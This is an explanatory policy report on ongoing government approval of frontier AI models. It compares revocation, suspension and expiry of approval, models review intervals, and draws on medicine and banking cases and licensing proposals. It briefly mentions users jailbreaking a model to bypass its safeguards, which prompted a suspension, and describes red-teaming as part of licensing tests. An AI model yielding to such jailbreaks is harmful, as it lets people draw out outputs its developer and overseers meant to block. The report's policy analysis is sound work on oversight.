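# Ongoing external approval of frontier AI systems, and what happens when overseers disagree

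## What ongoing approval of an AI system means

Ongoing approval of an AI system is permission to deploy it that the developer must keep or renew and that an overseer can withdraw. The developer is the company that builds the model and offers it to users, and the overseer is a body outside that company. Medicines, aircraft and banks are already subject to similar terms, but for AI the idea exists mostly in proposals. In the United States, the accord on AI that six technology chief executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, as the Associated Press noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Several bills in Congress would go further. In June 2026, the government used export controls to force two models from Anthropic offline.

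### Frontier models and how their risks change

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft a contract and debug a program, so nobody can examine all its uses in advance. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, their 2023 summary of a longer white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager preferred to define frontier AI by its danger, as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to severely threaten public safety, such as designing chemical weapons or exploiting flaws in safety-critical software.

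A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep that file on servers they control. When a user types a request into a web page or app, or another company's program sends one through an API (application programming interface, a standard connection between programs), the servers run the model on the request and send back the output. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, calls this "hosted inference" in a draft statute. He distinguishes it from running a model on the user's own device, and from open weights, where the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download and run.

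Ongoing approval is mainly a scheme for hosted models, because an overseer's control depends on how the developer distributes the model. A developer can switch off a hosted model for every user, but it can't recall model files that other people have copied. American export rules are also limited here, since they generally don't cover software that its owner has published without restricting redistribution, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

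Hosted models also change after release, so they need continued review. The US aviation regulator approves an aircraft design and then separately approves a manufacturer to make copies of it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) offers this two-step process as a template for AI. The analogy is loose because a hosted model has no fixed design to copy. Its developer can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller body of data) and offer the new version on the same web page. The developer can also connect it to tools such as a browser or a program that runs code, and a model that could only describe a cyberattack may then be able to carry one out.

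Sometimes the model stays the same and people learn something new about it. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that researchers regularly discover new abilities in existing models by wording their requests better. Users also find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Reports that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 led to the June 2026 suspension within days of the model's public release, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*.

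Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant information of this sort came to light, which requires someone to collect it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the main kinds of information used to monitor a model after release: where companies have integrated it and how much people use it, what happens inside particular applications, and records of incidents and effects.

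### Four arrangements for permission

The law can leave the decision to release a model entirely to its developer, as the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does. The order provides for a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful new model before they share it with other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes it as stopping short of formal licensing.

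In practice, a developer that waits for government approval is hard to tell apart from one that needs a permit. OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites an Axios report of 8 July 2026 that the administration had since given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Under one-time approval, a model is reviewed before release but not afterward. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, comes close to this. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying them. A substantial modification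 would trigger another review, but a newly found jailbreak apparently would not, because it doesn't change the model. Approval can also come before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a possible future in which regulators approve particular training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches.

Approval can instead last until an overseer revokes it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates of this kind and describes authorisation as "a continuing state, not a one-time approval". An overseer could revoke a certificate after a serious incident, or if the developer's evidence turned out to be wrong or incomplete, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or the regulator set new thresholds. Revocation ends an approval that would otherwise continue, while suspension stops it temporarily and leaves the final decision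 open.

Finally, approval can expire on a fixed date unless an overseer renews it. The European Union's AI Act has such a rule for certain high-risk systems. *Article 44*, in the European Commission's text, limits certificates to five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers and four years for a list of sensitive uses, and it requires a fresh assessment for any extension. The rule doesn't apply to frontier models as such, and its terms would be very long for them. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the next generation of models could have dangerous hacking abilities. By April 2026, when a four-year certificate from 2023 would still have been valid, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from general release because of such abilities, as Ball recounts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*.

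Revocation, suspension and refusal to renew all come under the heading of withdrawal of approval.

### The default rule

Revocation and expiry differ most when an overseer does nothing. If approval lasts until somebody revokes it, the system keeps running through any amount of delay or deadlock, but if approval expires, the same delay shuts the system down. Every arrangement has a default rule, written or not, that determines whether the system runs or stops when no decision is reached.

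A review before release needs a default rule too. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill gives the government 30 days for its evaluation, which may be extended by another 30. MeriTalk reports that the developer may deploy anyway if the government misses its deadline. This protects developers from an agency that delays their applications, but if the agency has too few staff to finish on time, a dangerous model could be released without anyone having judged it safe.

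### Kinds of overseer

An overseer can be any outside body with a say in whether an AI system stays in use. Its powers can range from publishing an opinion to issuing an order backed by heavy fines. If the law attaches a consequence to the overseer's refusal, the overseer can stop the system's use; otherwise, it can only advise.

Regulators are permanent agencies with specialist staff and powers set by statute. The European Commission is the regulator for general-purpose models in the EU, and under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A minister, or cabinet secretary in the United States, is a politician who answers to a president or prime minister and can usually act faster than a regulator. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous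 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Legislatures usually write the rules and leave individual cases to others, but they can also decide cases themselves. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that any AI company worth $1 billion or more should need approval from Congress to operate, renewed every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal is a framework and not yet a bill. Congress would approve the company, and federal officials would separately test and approve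 its high-risk systems.

Courts mostly review the decisions of other overseers. Once someone brings a case, a judge rules on whether the law allowed the decision, and can lift or uphold a stop. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argues that courts would immediately thwart a federal permit scheme for AI models that had no plausible basis in statute. LawAI concluded that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

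Independent auditors can only advise, unless a law or contract makes their findings binding. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Hiring an auditor doesn't oblige anyone to stop when the auditor objects. Gottheimer complains that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review.

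Any of these bodies can be a foreign authority to someone in another country. The European Commission is one for an American developer, and it has a say over the European market. European businesses that depend on an American model face the US Commerce Department, whose officials they have no vote over. Mondaq warns these businesses that they may lose access to tools they can't easily do without.

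Divided oversight means that several of these bodies have a say and may disagree. A single bill can create it. Gottheimer and Lawler's would have the Commerce Department write the regulations, in coordination with the Defense Department and others, and the NSA examine the models. If such bodies can't agree, the default rule determines what happens.

### Two kinds of error, and the argument over approval

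An overseer can make a wrongful stop, by withdrawing approval from an acceptable system, or miss a danger, by continuing to approve an unacceptable one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes a similar problem for the British government, whose citizens may be denied the benefits of AI by overly strict rules that do little to reduce global risk, but are left exposed to harm with few tools to defend themselves if it does nothing. Making it easier to stop a system generally leads to fewer missed dangers but more wrongful stops, unless the evidence also improves.

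Wrongly stopping the use of a frontier model can itself be dangerous. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected firms, including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft according to Ball, so that they could find and patch security holes in important software. The hacking skill that makes the model a threat also makes it useful to defenders, and taking it away from them would leave some of those holes open.

The main case for ongoing approval is that the relevant facts keep changing after release, so a single decision at release isn't enough, and that the developer is the wrong party to keep making that decision. A developer earns money for as long as its model runs, while much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on people who never used the product. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection and raised licensing as a possible remedy, though they were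 unsure whether it was warranted or feasible at the time. The white paper behind their summary had co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and they told readers that suspicion of industry bias was healthy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is scathing about how the government handled the June suspension, but still supports the principle that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears.

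The main argument against ongoing approval is that the power to withdraw it is too much power over too broad a technology. Ball doubts that one licensing body could handle the whole range of risks from a general-purpose model, and he expects both the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on that body. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that a government that controls a developer's access to revenue can extract concessions, which may begin as reasonable safety demands and end as control over speech. The institute was writing about vetting before release, but its worry applies with more force to ongoing approval, because the government keeps its leverage after release. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* draws a similar lesson from June 2026, that developers can lose their flagship products with little warning and under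 criteria the public has never seen.

Better procedure would meet part of this objection. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle and asks for published thresholds, fixed timelines, outcomes that outsiders can follow, and officials accountable for those outcomes. These would make an arbitrary stop harder to order and easier to challenge, but they wouldn't resolve Ball's doubt about scope. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee. That is a reason for outside checks, but also some reason to doubt how much the checkers will be able to see.

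Two broad designs, licensing and parliamentary confidence, keep the approval decision open after release. Under licensing, a developer needs permission to deploy a system lawfully and must meet stated conditions. Disputes over withdrawing that permission are usually about whether the developer met them. Under parliamentary confidence, a government holds office only while an elected assembly supports it, and the assembly can use a confidence vote to remove a government that has broken no law. Applied to AI, a designated body could end a system's approval because it no longer trusted the system, without having to prove a breach.

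## Expiry, renewal and revocation

An approval can last until an overseer revokes it or expire unless an overseer renews it, and the law has to specify which, whether the overseer is a licensing agency or an assembly. The choice matters because overseers are sometimes late, short of staff or afraid of the consequences of a decision.

### The two cycles

Suppose a regulator has given a hosted model an approval with no end date, and a security researcher then reports a jailbreak that gets the model to write working attack code. An official has to judge the report serious enough to open a case. The regulator's staff then test the model, tell the developer what they found and give it a chance to reply or fix the problem. A senior official signs a revocation order, which the developer may appeal. If the developer loses, it switches the model off. The model keeps running until then, and if the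 case stalls at any step, it stays on.

If the approval has an end date, the developer applies for renewal in advance, submitting test results and a record of incidents. Staff check the application and may ask for more information. A senior official then renews the approval, perhaps on new conditions, or refuses. Under strict expiry, if the official has not renewed the approval by the end date, the developer must switch the model off, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. Lawmakers often soften this rule.

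If the regulator has forty cases and enough staff for ten, revocation leaves thirty reports of danger unread and the public carrying the risk, while strict expiry takes products away from thirty developers even though there may be nothing wrong with them. The expiry backlog is much more visible, because customers complain when a product disappears, whereas a system waiting for an investigator stays in use. Complaints might get the regulator more staff, but they might also lead officials to approve renewal applications they have barely read.

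A vacancy can be worse than a backlog. If only one office-holder has the legal power to renew and revoke approvals and the office is empty, nobody can revoke an approval, however strong the evidence against the system. Under strict expiry, nobody can renew one either, so systems must shut down in the order of their renewal dates, regardless of how dangerous they are.

Reluctance is harder to design around. An official who doesn't want to confront a popular company can fail to act on a revocation case, leaving no record of a decision. Expiry removes that option, because the system continues only if the official signs a renewal. But an official who dreads the effects of a stop can still sign every renewal.

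A developer facing revocation gains by contesting each finding and answering slowly, because its product stays on sale during the proceedings. Under strict expiry, it gains by applying early with a complete file. Expiry also usually puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the system is still acceptable, whereas a regulator seeking revocation has to show that something is wrong.

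### How often to review

Expiry also forces someone to choose an interval. Suppose reviews come every T months, and each review catches an existing fault with probability d. If the fault appears at a random moment between two reviews, it waits half an interval on average for the next one. Each time a review misses it, it stays in use for another full interval. On average it takes 1/d reviews to catch the fault, so it survives 1/d − 1 full intervals after the first review. The average time in use is therefore

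T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

More reviews also mean more chances to refuse an acceptable system. If each review wrongly refuses such a system with probability f, and there are n reviews a year, the yearly chance of at least one wrongful refusal is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The results below use a d of 0.8 and an f of 2%, both chosen for illustration.

| Reviews | Average time a fault stays in use | Yearly chance of a wrongful stop |
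|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 9 months | 2% |
| Half-yearly | 4.5 months | about 4% |
| Quarterly | 2.25 months | about 8% |
| Monthly | 0.75 months | about 21.5% |

Moving from half-yearly to monthly reviews cuts how long a fault lasts by five-sixths, but it also gives an acceptable system a more than one-in-five chance of being wrongly stopped in any given year. The better schedule depends on how much harm the fault can do in four months and how much harm a stop causes.

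The model assumes that reviews are independent of each other, that nobody detects a fault between reviews, and that a refusal stops the system at once. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If reviewers rerun the same tests each time, and those tests can't detect one fault in five, more frequent reviews will find the other four sooner but never find the fifth. The average life of a fault then has no limit unless somebody outside the review notices the faults that the tests miss. Repeating the same tests also makes the figure for wrongful stops too high, because an acceptable system that passes a badly designed test in January will probably pass it again in February. Frequent reviews also matter much less if users and researchers report most faults within days.

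A shorter interval may also leave less time for each review. If monthly reviews each catch one fault in five, faults stay in use for 4.5 months on average, the same as with half-yearly reviews that each catch four in five. A regulator that spread the same staff over six times as many reviews could detect faults no faster and make many more wrongful refusals.

The model can also estimate the effects of a backlog. Suppose the regulator fails to complete one in twenty of its scheduled half-yearly reviews. If approval lasts until revoked, the system keeps running after a missed review, and the average fault lasts about 4.9 months instead of 4.5. Under strict expiry, a missed review shuts the system down. This shortens the average fault slightly, to about 4.4 months, but raises the yearly chance of a wrongful stop from 4% to about 13%. With monthly renewals, that chance would be about 58%. Strict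 expiry at short intervals therefore needs a regulator that almost never misses a deadline.

### Makena and Credit Suisse

Real overseers also take time to end an approval after finding a fault, and in medicine this can take longer than any plausible review interval. American drug approvals have no end date. They continue until the company asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to withdraw them or the agency begins a withdrawal itself, according to *Regulatory Corner*, a guide from the consultancy Prometrika.

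The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in February 2011 under accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market on early evidence if the company then runs a further trial. That trial enrolled about 1,700 women and showed no benefit when its results came out in 2019. The FDA's outside advisers split, with nine voting to withdraw the drug and seven voting to keep it on sale while the company gathered more evidence. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The company used its legal right to request a hearing, which the FDA held two years later. The advisers there voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the agency ended the approval in April 2023.

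Doctors could therefore keep prescribing Makena for about four years after the trial failed. More frequent reviews would not have helped, because the FDA already had the evidence. The delay came from the procedure for withdrawing approval, which Congress has since shortened.

Makena was an unusually contested case, but withdrawals of cancer drugs have not been quick either. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers the 167 uses of cancer drugs to which the FDA granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had gained full approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were unresolved. The median time to full approval was 3.1 years, and the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years.

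Banking offers a plainer example of reluctance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor's powers as a ladder, from sending a letter to withdrawing a bank's licence. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023.

Rosenbacke and colleagues take this as a reminder that a supervisor has to use its powers as well as hold them. But taking the licence from a bank of that size would probably have set off the collapse that FINMA wanted to prevent, so the threat may never have been believable. FINMA said afterwards that its toolkit needed strengthening, which suggests that it also lacked powers it could use without wrecking the bank. The paper's account of the episode is only a few sentences long, too short to show how much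 FINMA was held back by timidity and how much by a lack of good options.

If Credit Suisse's licence had expired at regular intervals, FINMA would have had to decide each time whether to renew it. But many depositors would have moved their money out before the renewal date. A frontier developer could have a milder version of this problem, because businesses won't want to build software on a model whose approval might expire next month. And once many businesses depend on a model, officials will find it harder to refuse renewal.

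Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest requiring the supervisor to record its decisions not to act, and having someone review them. This remedy doesn't need an expiry date. An official could still leave a dangerous system running, but would have to record that choice and the reasons for it.

### When a renewal is still pending

Under section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity has made a timely and sufficient application for renewal, the licence does not expire until the agency makes a final decision. An agency with a backlog therefore can't close a business merely by failing to process its application. The same subsection requires the agency to give the holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking a licence, unless the holder acted wilfully or public health, interest or safety requires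 otherwise.

This rule could surprise the drafters of an AI statute. If Congress created a one-year licence and said nothing about pending renewals, a developer that applied on time could keep its model running for as long as the agency took to decide. Congress can displace the rule, but only expressly. The rule doesn't cover approvals by Congress, because the Act does not count Congress as an agency. Unless the bill said otherwise, a company could lose its ten-year charter under Representative Jayapal's proposal because Congress was occupied with other business.

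The EU has a similar rule for medicines that it approves early, on incomplete clinical evidence, to meet an unmet medical need. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* makes these conditional authorisations valid for one year at a time and requires the company to complete further studies. The company must apply for renewal at least six months before the authorisation expires, so its first report on those studies covers at most about six months of new work. A scientific committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) then has 90 days to give an opinion. If the company applied on time, the authorisation remains valid until the European Commission decides on the renewal. The stated purpose of this extension is to ensure that medicines leave the market only for public health reasons.

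In practice, the one-year limit affects only companies that apply for renewal late or not at all. If the overseer is late in deciding, the medicine stays on sale, as it would if approval lasted until revoked.

Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how long that can last. The disease is fatal, and no other authorised drug existed for it. The EU authorised Translarna in July 2014, but two follow-up studies failed to confirm that it worked. The committee recommended against renewal in September 2023, and again in January 2024 after the company asked for a re-examination. According to EMA (2024), the Commission sent the question back in May 2024, asking whether the data were complete enough and whether newer publications changed anything, and a court judgment in another case led EMA to convene a new group of expert advisers. The committee reached the same conclusion in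 June 2024, and the company asked for another re-examination. Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna ataluren* dates a further negative opinion to October. The Commission refused renewal on 28 March 2025, according to EMA's *Translarna* page.

The authorisation had remained in force for 18 months after the committee's first negative opinion. The company had the burden of proof throughout and never met it, but the default rule kept the drug on the market during the dispute. A law that places the burden of proof on the company can therefore still be lenient while a dispute is unresolved.

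Makena's approval, which had no end date, lasted just over twelve years, and Translarna's, which was renewable every year, lasted just under eleven. Despite this difference, both regulators left an unproven drug on sale for about a decade. If we add an 18-month decision to the model, a fault lasts 27 months on average with yearly reviews that catch 80% of faults. Monthly reviews would reduce that to about 19 months, but no review schedule could reduce it below the 18 months the decision takes.

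*The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* argues that conditional authorisations ought to be reversible but in practice "barely are", and uses Translarna as its example. But it would be unfair to judge the European system by that drug alone. The EU revoked the authorisation of Lartruvo, a cancer drug, after a trial found that patients who received it alongside standard chemotherapy lived no longer than those on chemotherapy alone. *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries* recounts the case and notes that regulators have milder options when a follow-up study has disappointing results, such as allowing more time for data or narrowing the group of patients who may receive the drug.

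In *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) followed all 26 cancer drugs that received conditional authorisation in those years. At the end of March 2025, 14 were still conditional, ten had moved to standard authorisation and two had left the scheme, one after a recommendation against renewal and the other at its maker's request. The last evidence regulators required was due a median of almost four years after approval.

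The law provides for annual reviews, but for such a drug the reviews in the first three years have little chance of settling whether it works, because the decisive study isn't finished. The effective interval on that question is closer to four years. Four of the 14 drugs that were still conditional were past their last listed due date, including the breast cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan, which was three years past. Yearly renewal can therefore go on for years without a final answer. The companies may still have delivered what they owed, since regulators can take time over new data or ask for more.

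Yearly renewal doesn't obviously end more approvals, either. Among the American cancer approvals that had reached an outcome, 23% ended in withdrawal. In the European group, two out of twelve did, or 17%. The groups are too different to rank the two systems, and the European one is tiny, but these figures don't suggest that an expiry date made regulators more willing to end an approval.

EU authorisations for ordinary medicines currently need renewing after five years. Under a reform that RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) dates to 23 December 2026, they will be valid indefinitely by default, though EMA's scientific committees will still be able to require a renewal on safety grounds. EMA welcomed the end of an "unnecessary administrative burden". The new rules should apply from 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

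That objection comes from people with long experience of routine expiry, but it applies poorly to frontier AI. The chemical in a medicine stays the same from year to year, while developers update their models and connect them to new tools. Wrongly stopping a model is also easier to reverse than wrongly letting it run. A developer can switch a hosted model back on within hours, though its customers will have lost work in the meantime, but nobody can take back stolen data or a published method of attack. For models with dangerous abilities, this is a reason for a stricter default than the one for medicines.

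A legislature could limit the extension. For example, an approval might continue for 60 days past its end date while the overseer finished its review, and then lapse. A short backlog wouldn't force a product off the market, and a developer would gain little by dragging out the procedure. But if the post of the official who signs approvals stayed vacant for long, every system's approval would eventually lapse, so the law would also need to name a deputy who could sign. The rule has to cover both slow overseers and ones that can't agree. When two EU committees failed to give an opinion on renewing the approval of a genetically modified maize, MON 810, the Commission renewed it anyway, in a decision published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

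### Permission as a continuing state

*AI Deployment Authorisation*, the 2026 proposal by the engineer Daniel Djan Saparning, calls for certificates that expire and can also be revoked. Overseers would approve each deployment separately, meaning a particular system in a particular country and field, such as a diagnostic tool in a European hospital. A general-purpose model would need many approvals.

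The overseer would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on five measures: risk, alignment (how well the system's behaviour fits human goals and legal requirements), externality (its effects on third parties), control (how reliably people can override or shut down the system) and auditability (the quality of its logs and records). In high-risk fields the lowest of the five scores must reach the regulator's threshold, so a high control score can't make up for a low auditability score. Where lives, critical infrastructure or national security are at stake, the lower end of each score's margin of error must reach the threshold too.

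The formula must be corrected before it can be used. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily, which is presumably the reverse of what he intends.

A deployment that passes gets a digitally signed certificate that states its scope, expiry date and revocation status. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could check at any time whether the certificate was still valid. Permission is treated as a continuing state, so the certificate's status can change on any day.

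The overseer could suspend or revoke a certificate on any of four grounds, which would differ greatly in practice. The first is a rise in the regulator's thresholds, which requires no investigation but could put hundreds of systems out of compliance on the same day. The second and third, a serious incident and a change beyond the approved scope, come to the overseer's attention only if somebody reports them. The fourth, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, is the hardest to establish because much of the evidence comes from the developer. Saparning tries to address this by storing each document with a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The hash can show that nobody has changed a test report since the developer filed it, but not that the report was true.

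Saparning also proposes automatic withdrawal: if an update or an incident pushes a score below the legal threshold, the certificate would become invalid without a further decision. A reluctant official could then not block the final step. Computer chips that stop working when a licence runs out would have the same effect. But a score changes only when someone reruns the tests. If the regulator has no staff to do that, the old score stands and the system keeps running.

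The proposal is weakest on the default rule. Saparning gives certificates expiry dates but sets out no procedure for renewing them and doesn't say what happens while a renewal is pending. If required evidence is missing at the assessment, the policy in force determines whether the deployment is refused or sent to a human reviewer. Whoever writes that policy would therefore decide what happens to deployments during a backlog, and experience with medicines suggests they would come under pressure to let systems run.

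Strict expiry is easier to justify when the likely failure is that people forget. An AI agent carries out a standing instruction on its own, often for months, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it continues after the person who gave the instruction has moved to another job. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, though they warn that the survey was done for a company selling control tools and is only a rough guide. They want every agent to have a named owner, a written purpose and an end date after which it stops unless someone renews it. If nobody remembers what an agent is for, stopping it will usually do little harm, unlike stopping a model that thousands of businesses use.

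A stop can also have an end date. The same paper recommends letting supervisors inside AI companies order a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. A supervisor could then act on early evidence without taking a product off the market indefinitely, which should make cautious supervisors more willing to use the power. However, the default then favours the developer, because if the independent body is short of members or can't decide, the stop lapses and the model goes back into service, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault.

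## Licensing regimes for frontier AI

Renewal and revocation are the last stages of what political scientists call approval regulation. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define it as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

A law can require tests without giving a regulator a veto over release, or the reverse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report certain test results to the government but gave no official a veto. Many trade licences involve a veto but no prescribed experiments. Carpenter and Ezell argue that tests and a veto strengthen each other. A company that can't sell without the regulator's consent has a reason to test properly, and will usually run more tests than it would have chosen to. It also has a reason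 to behave well after approval, because it will soon need approval for another product. Drug companies earn most from their newest drugs, but frontier developers replace their products much faster, so they should feel this pressure more strongly. An overseer too timid to withdraw a popular model may still have some influence over its developer, which will need approval for its next one.

### From application to withdrawal

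No Western government issues a full licence of this kind for frontier models, so the steps here combine several proposals.

The law has to determine who must apply for a licence before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Most proposals use training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, as a proxy for danger. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the threshold on which governments were converging by 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so its developer would not have needed a licence. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only a handful of the largest models. But better data and methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. If the threshold rises while the compute needed for a dangerous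 ability falls, models as capable as those licensed a year earlier will not be reviewed.

The developer then files an application describing the abilities it expects the model to have, how it will protect the weights from theft, which tests it will run and how it would shut the model down. Some proposals call this a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Nuclear plant operators have to make one.

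The developer's staff and outside specialists then test whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and how reliably it does what its users and developer intend. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. The regulator can ask for more tests or stronger safeguards before it decides.

A 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues sketches a graded scale for deciding whether and how to release a model. If tests show that severe harm is very unlikely, the developer may release the model without special restrictions. If the results are inconclusive, the developer monitors the model more closely, perhaps for a year. If only some uses are dangerous, the developer blocks those uses, checks customers' identities and limits fine-tuning. If the model poses severe risks that nobody can reduce with enough confidence,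 the developer doesn't release it and considers deleting it.

These restrictions become conditions of the licence. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, adds a duty to monitor users' prompts and the model's answers, and to report new dangers as they appear. Experience with medicines suggests that companies will be slower to meet conditions once they have the approval they wanted. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies and had submitted another eight for review.

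Finally, the regulator can withdraw the licence. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that a licence be "granted and sustained" only while the developer showed that it met the safety standards, and they pointed to banking, where supervisors can revoke a licence for serious breaches. In principle, this keeps the burden of proof on the developer throughout. But their account of licensing includes no renewal date or deadline for a decision, so in practice the licence would last until the regulator revoked it.

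### What the licence covers

The white paper would have required licences only for the riskiest AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley went further in a September 2023 framework that called for an independent body to license developers. ControlAI, a campaign group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, sets out a more detailed plan for an American agency with three kinds of licence in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Belfield proposes what he calls release gate regulation.

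| Proposal | What needs permission | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide deployment of a model, and possibly its development | Revocation, if the developer no longer meets the standards |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | Developing an advanced general-purpose model | The licence depends on continued testing and incident reporting |
| ControlAI | Large training runs, large data centres and applications | A board can order a shutdown |
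| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Release of a model, and perhaps in time its training | Oversight continues after release, but with no stated rule for withdrawal |

Licensing the developer is the simplest arrangement, because one decision covers everything the company makes. It is also the hardest licence to revoke, because doing so would shut down every model the company runs, including those with nothing wrong with them. The Swiss supervisor had a similar problem with Credit Suisse. Licensing each model separately would let the overseer stop one model without stopping the others.

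A licence for the training run lets the regulator act before the model has any customers. Refusal costs the developer money but takes nothing away from users, so an official who wouldn't dare to switch off a popular model might still refuse permission to train a new one. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Better evidence becomes available as the project moves from training to release and then into wide use, when the decision to stop it is harder to make.

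Another reason Anderljung and colleagues considered development licences was that the danger starts before a model's release. Thieves can steal the model before then, and companies often use new models internally or try them out on contractors first. Licensing at this stage has precedents. American law requires a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

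Smith uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how separate licences could fit together. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, OpenAI would need one to train a model in them, and OpenAI would then apply for another to release it. He also describes a single licence, granted before development begins, that the developer must keep in good standing throughout. Separate licences would give a regulator that missed a problem at one stage another chance to catch it at the next, while the single licence doesn't require a new decision after it is granted.

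ControlAI's training licence would apply above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold Belfield describes. Its data-centre licence would apply to sites capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, a speed that about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach. A site at that limit would need to run continuously for a little over three years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so the rule would cover sites far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. This would make it harder for a developer to avoid notice by splitting a large run among several small sites, but the agency would have many more licences to process and check.

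The third ControlAI licence covers uses. A company that builds an application on a licensed model would have to declare the application's purpose and intended sector. Applications substantially similar to ones already licensed, with no significant increase in ability, would get automatic approval. This default in favour of running is sensible for a customer-service program like many others built on the same model, but it works only if somebody checks that new applications really are similar.

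ControlAI's plan would give an AI Security Board of experts the power to order shutdowns and set the thresholds for licences. The agency would also have a panel of commissioners from both political parties. The plan doesn't say how the board would vote, how much evidence it would need or whether the commissioners could overrule it, including when it wanted to stop a model and they didn't.

Under Belfield's proposal, a company that broke the rules might lose the right to accumulate the large numbers of advanced chips that frontier training requires. This penalty seriously threatens a developer's next model but has less effect on its current one, which can keep running on the chips the company already has.

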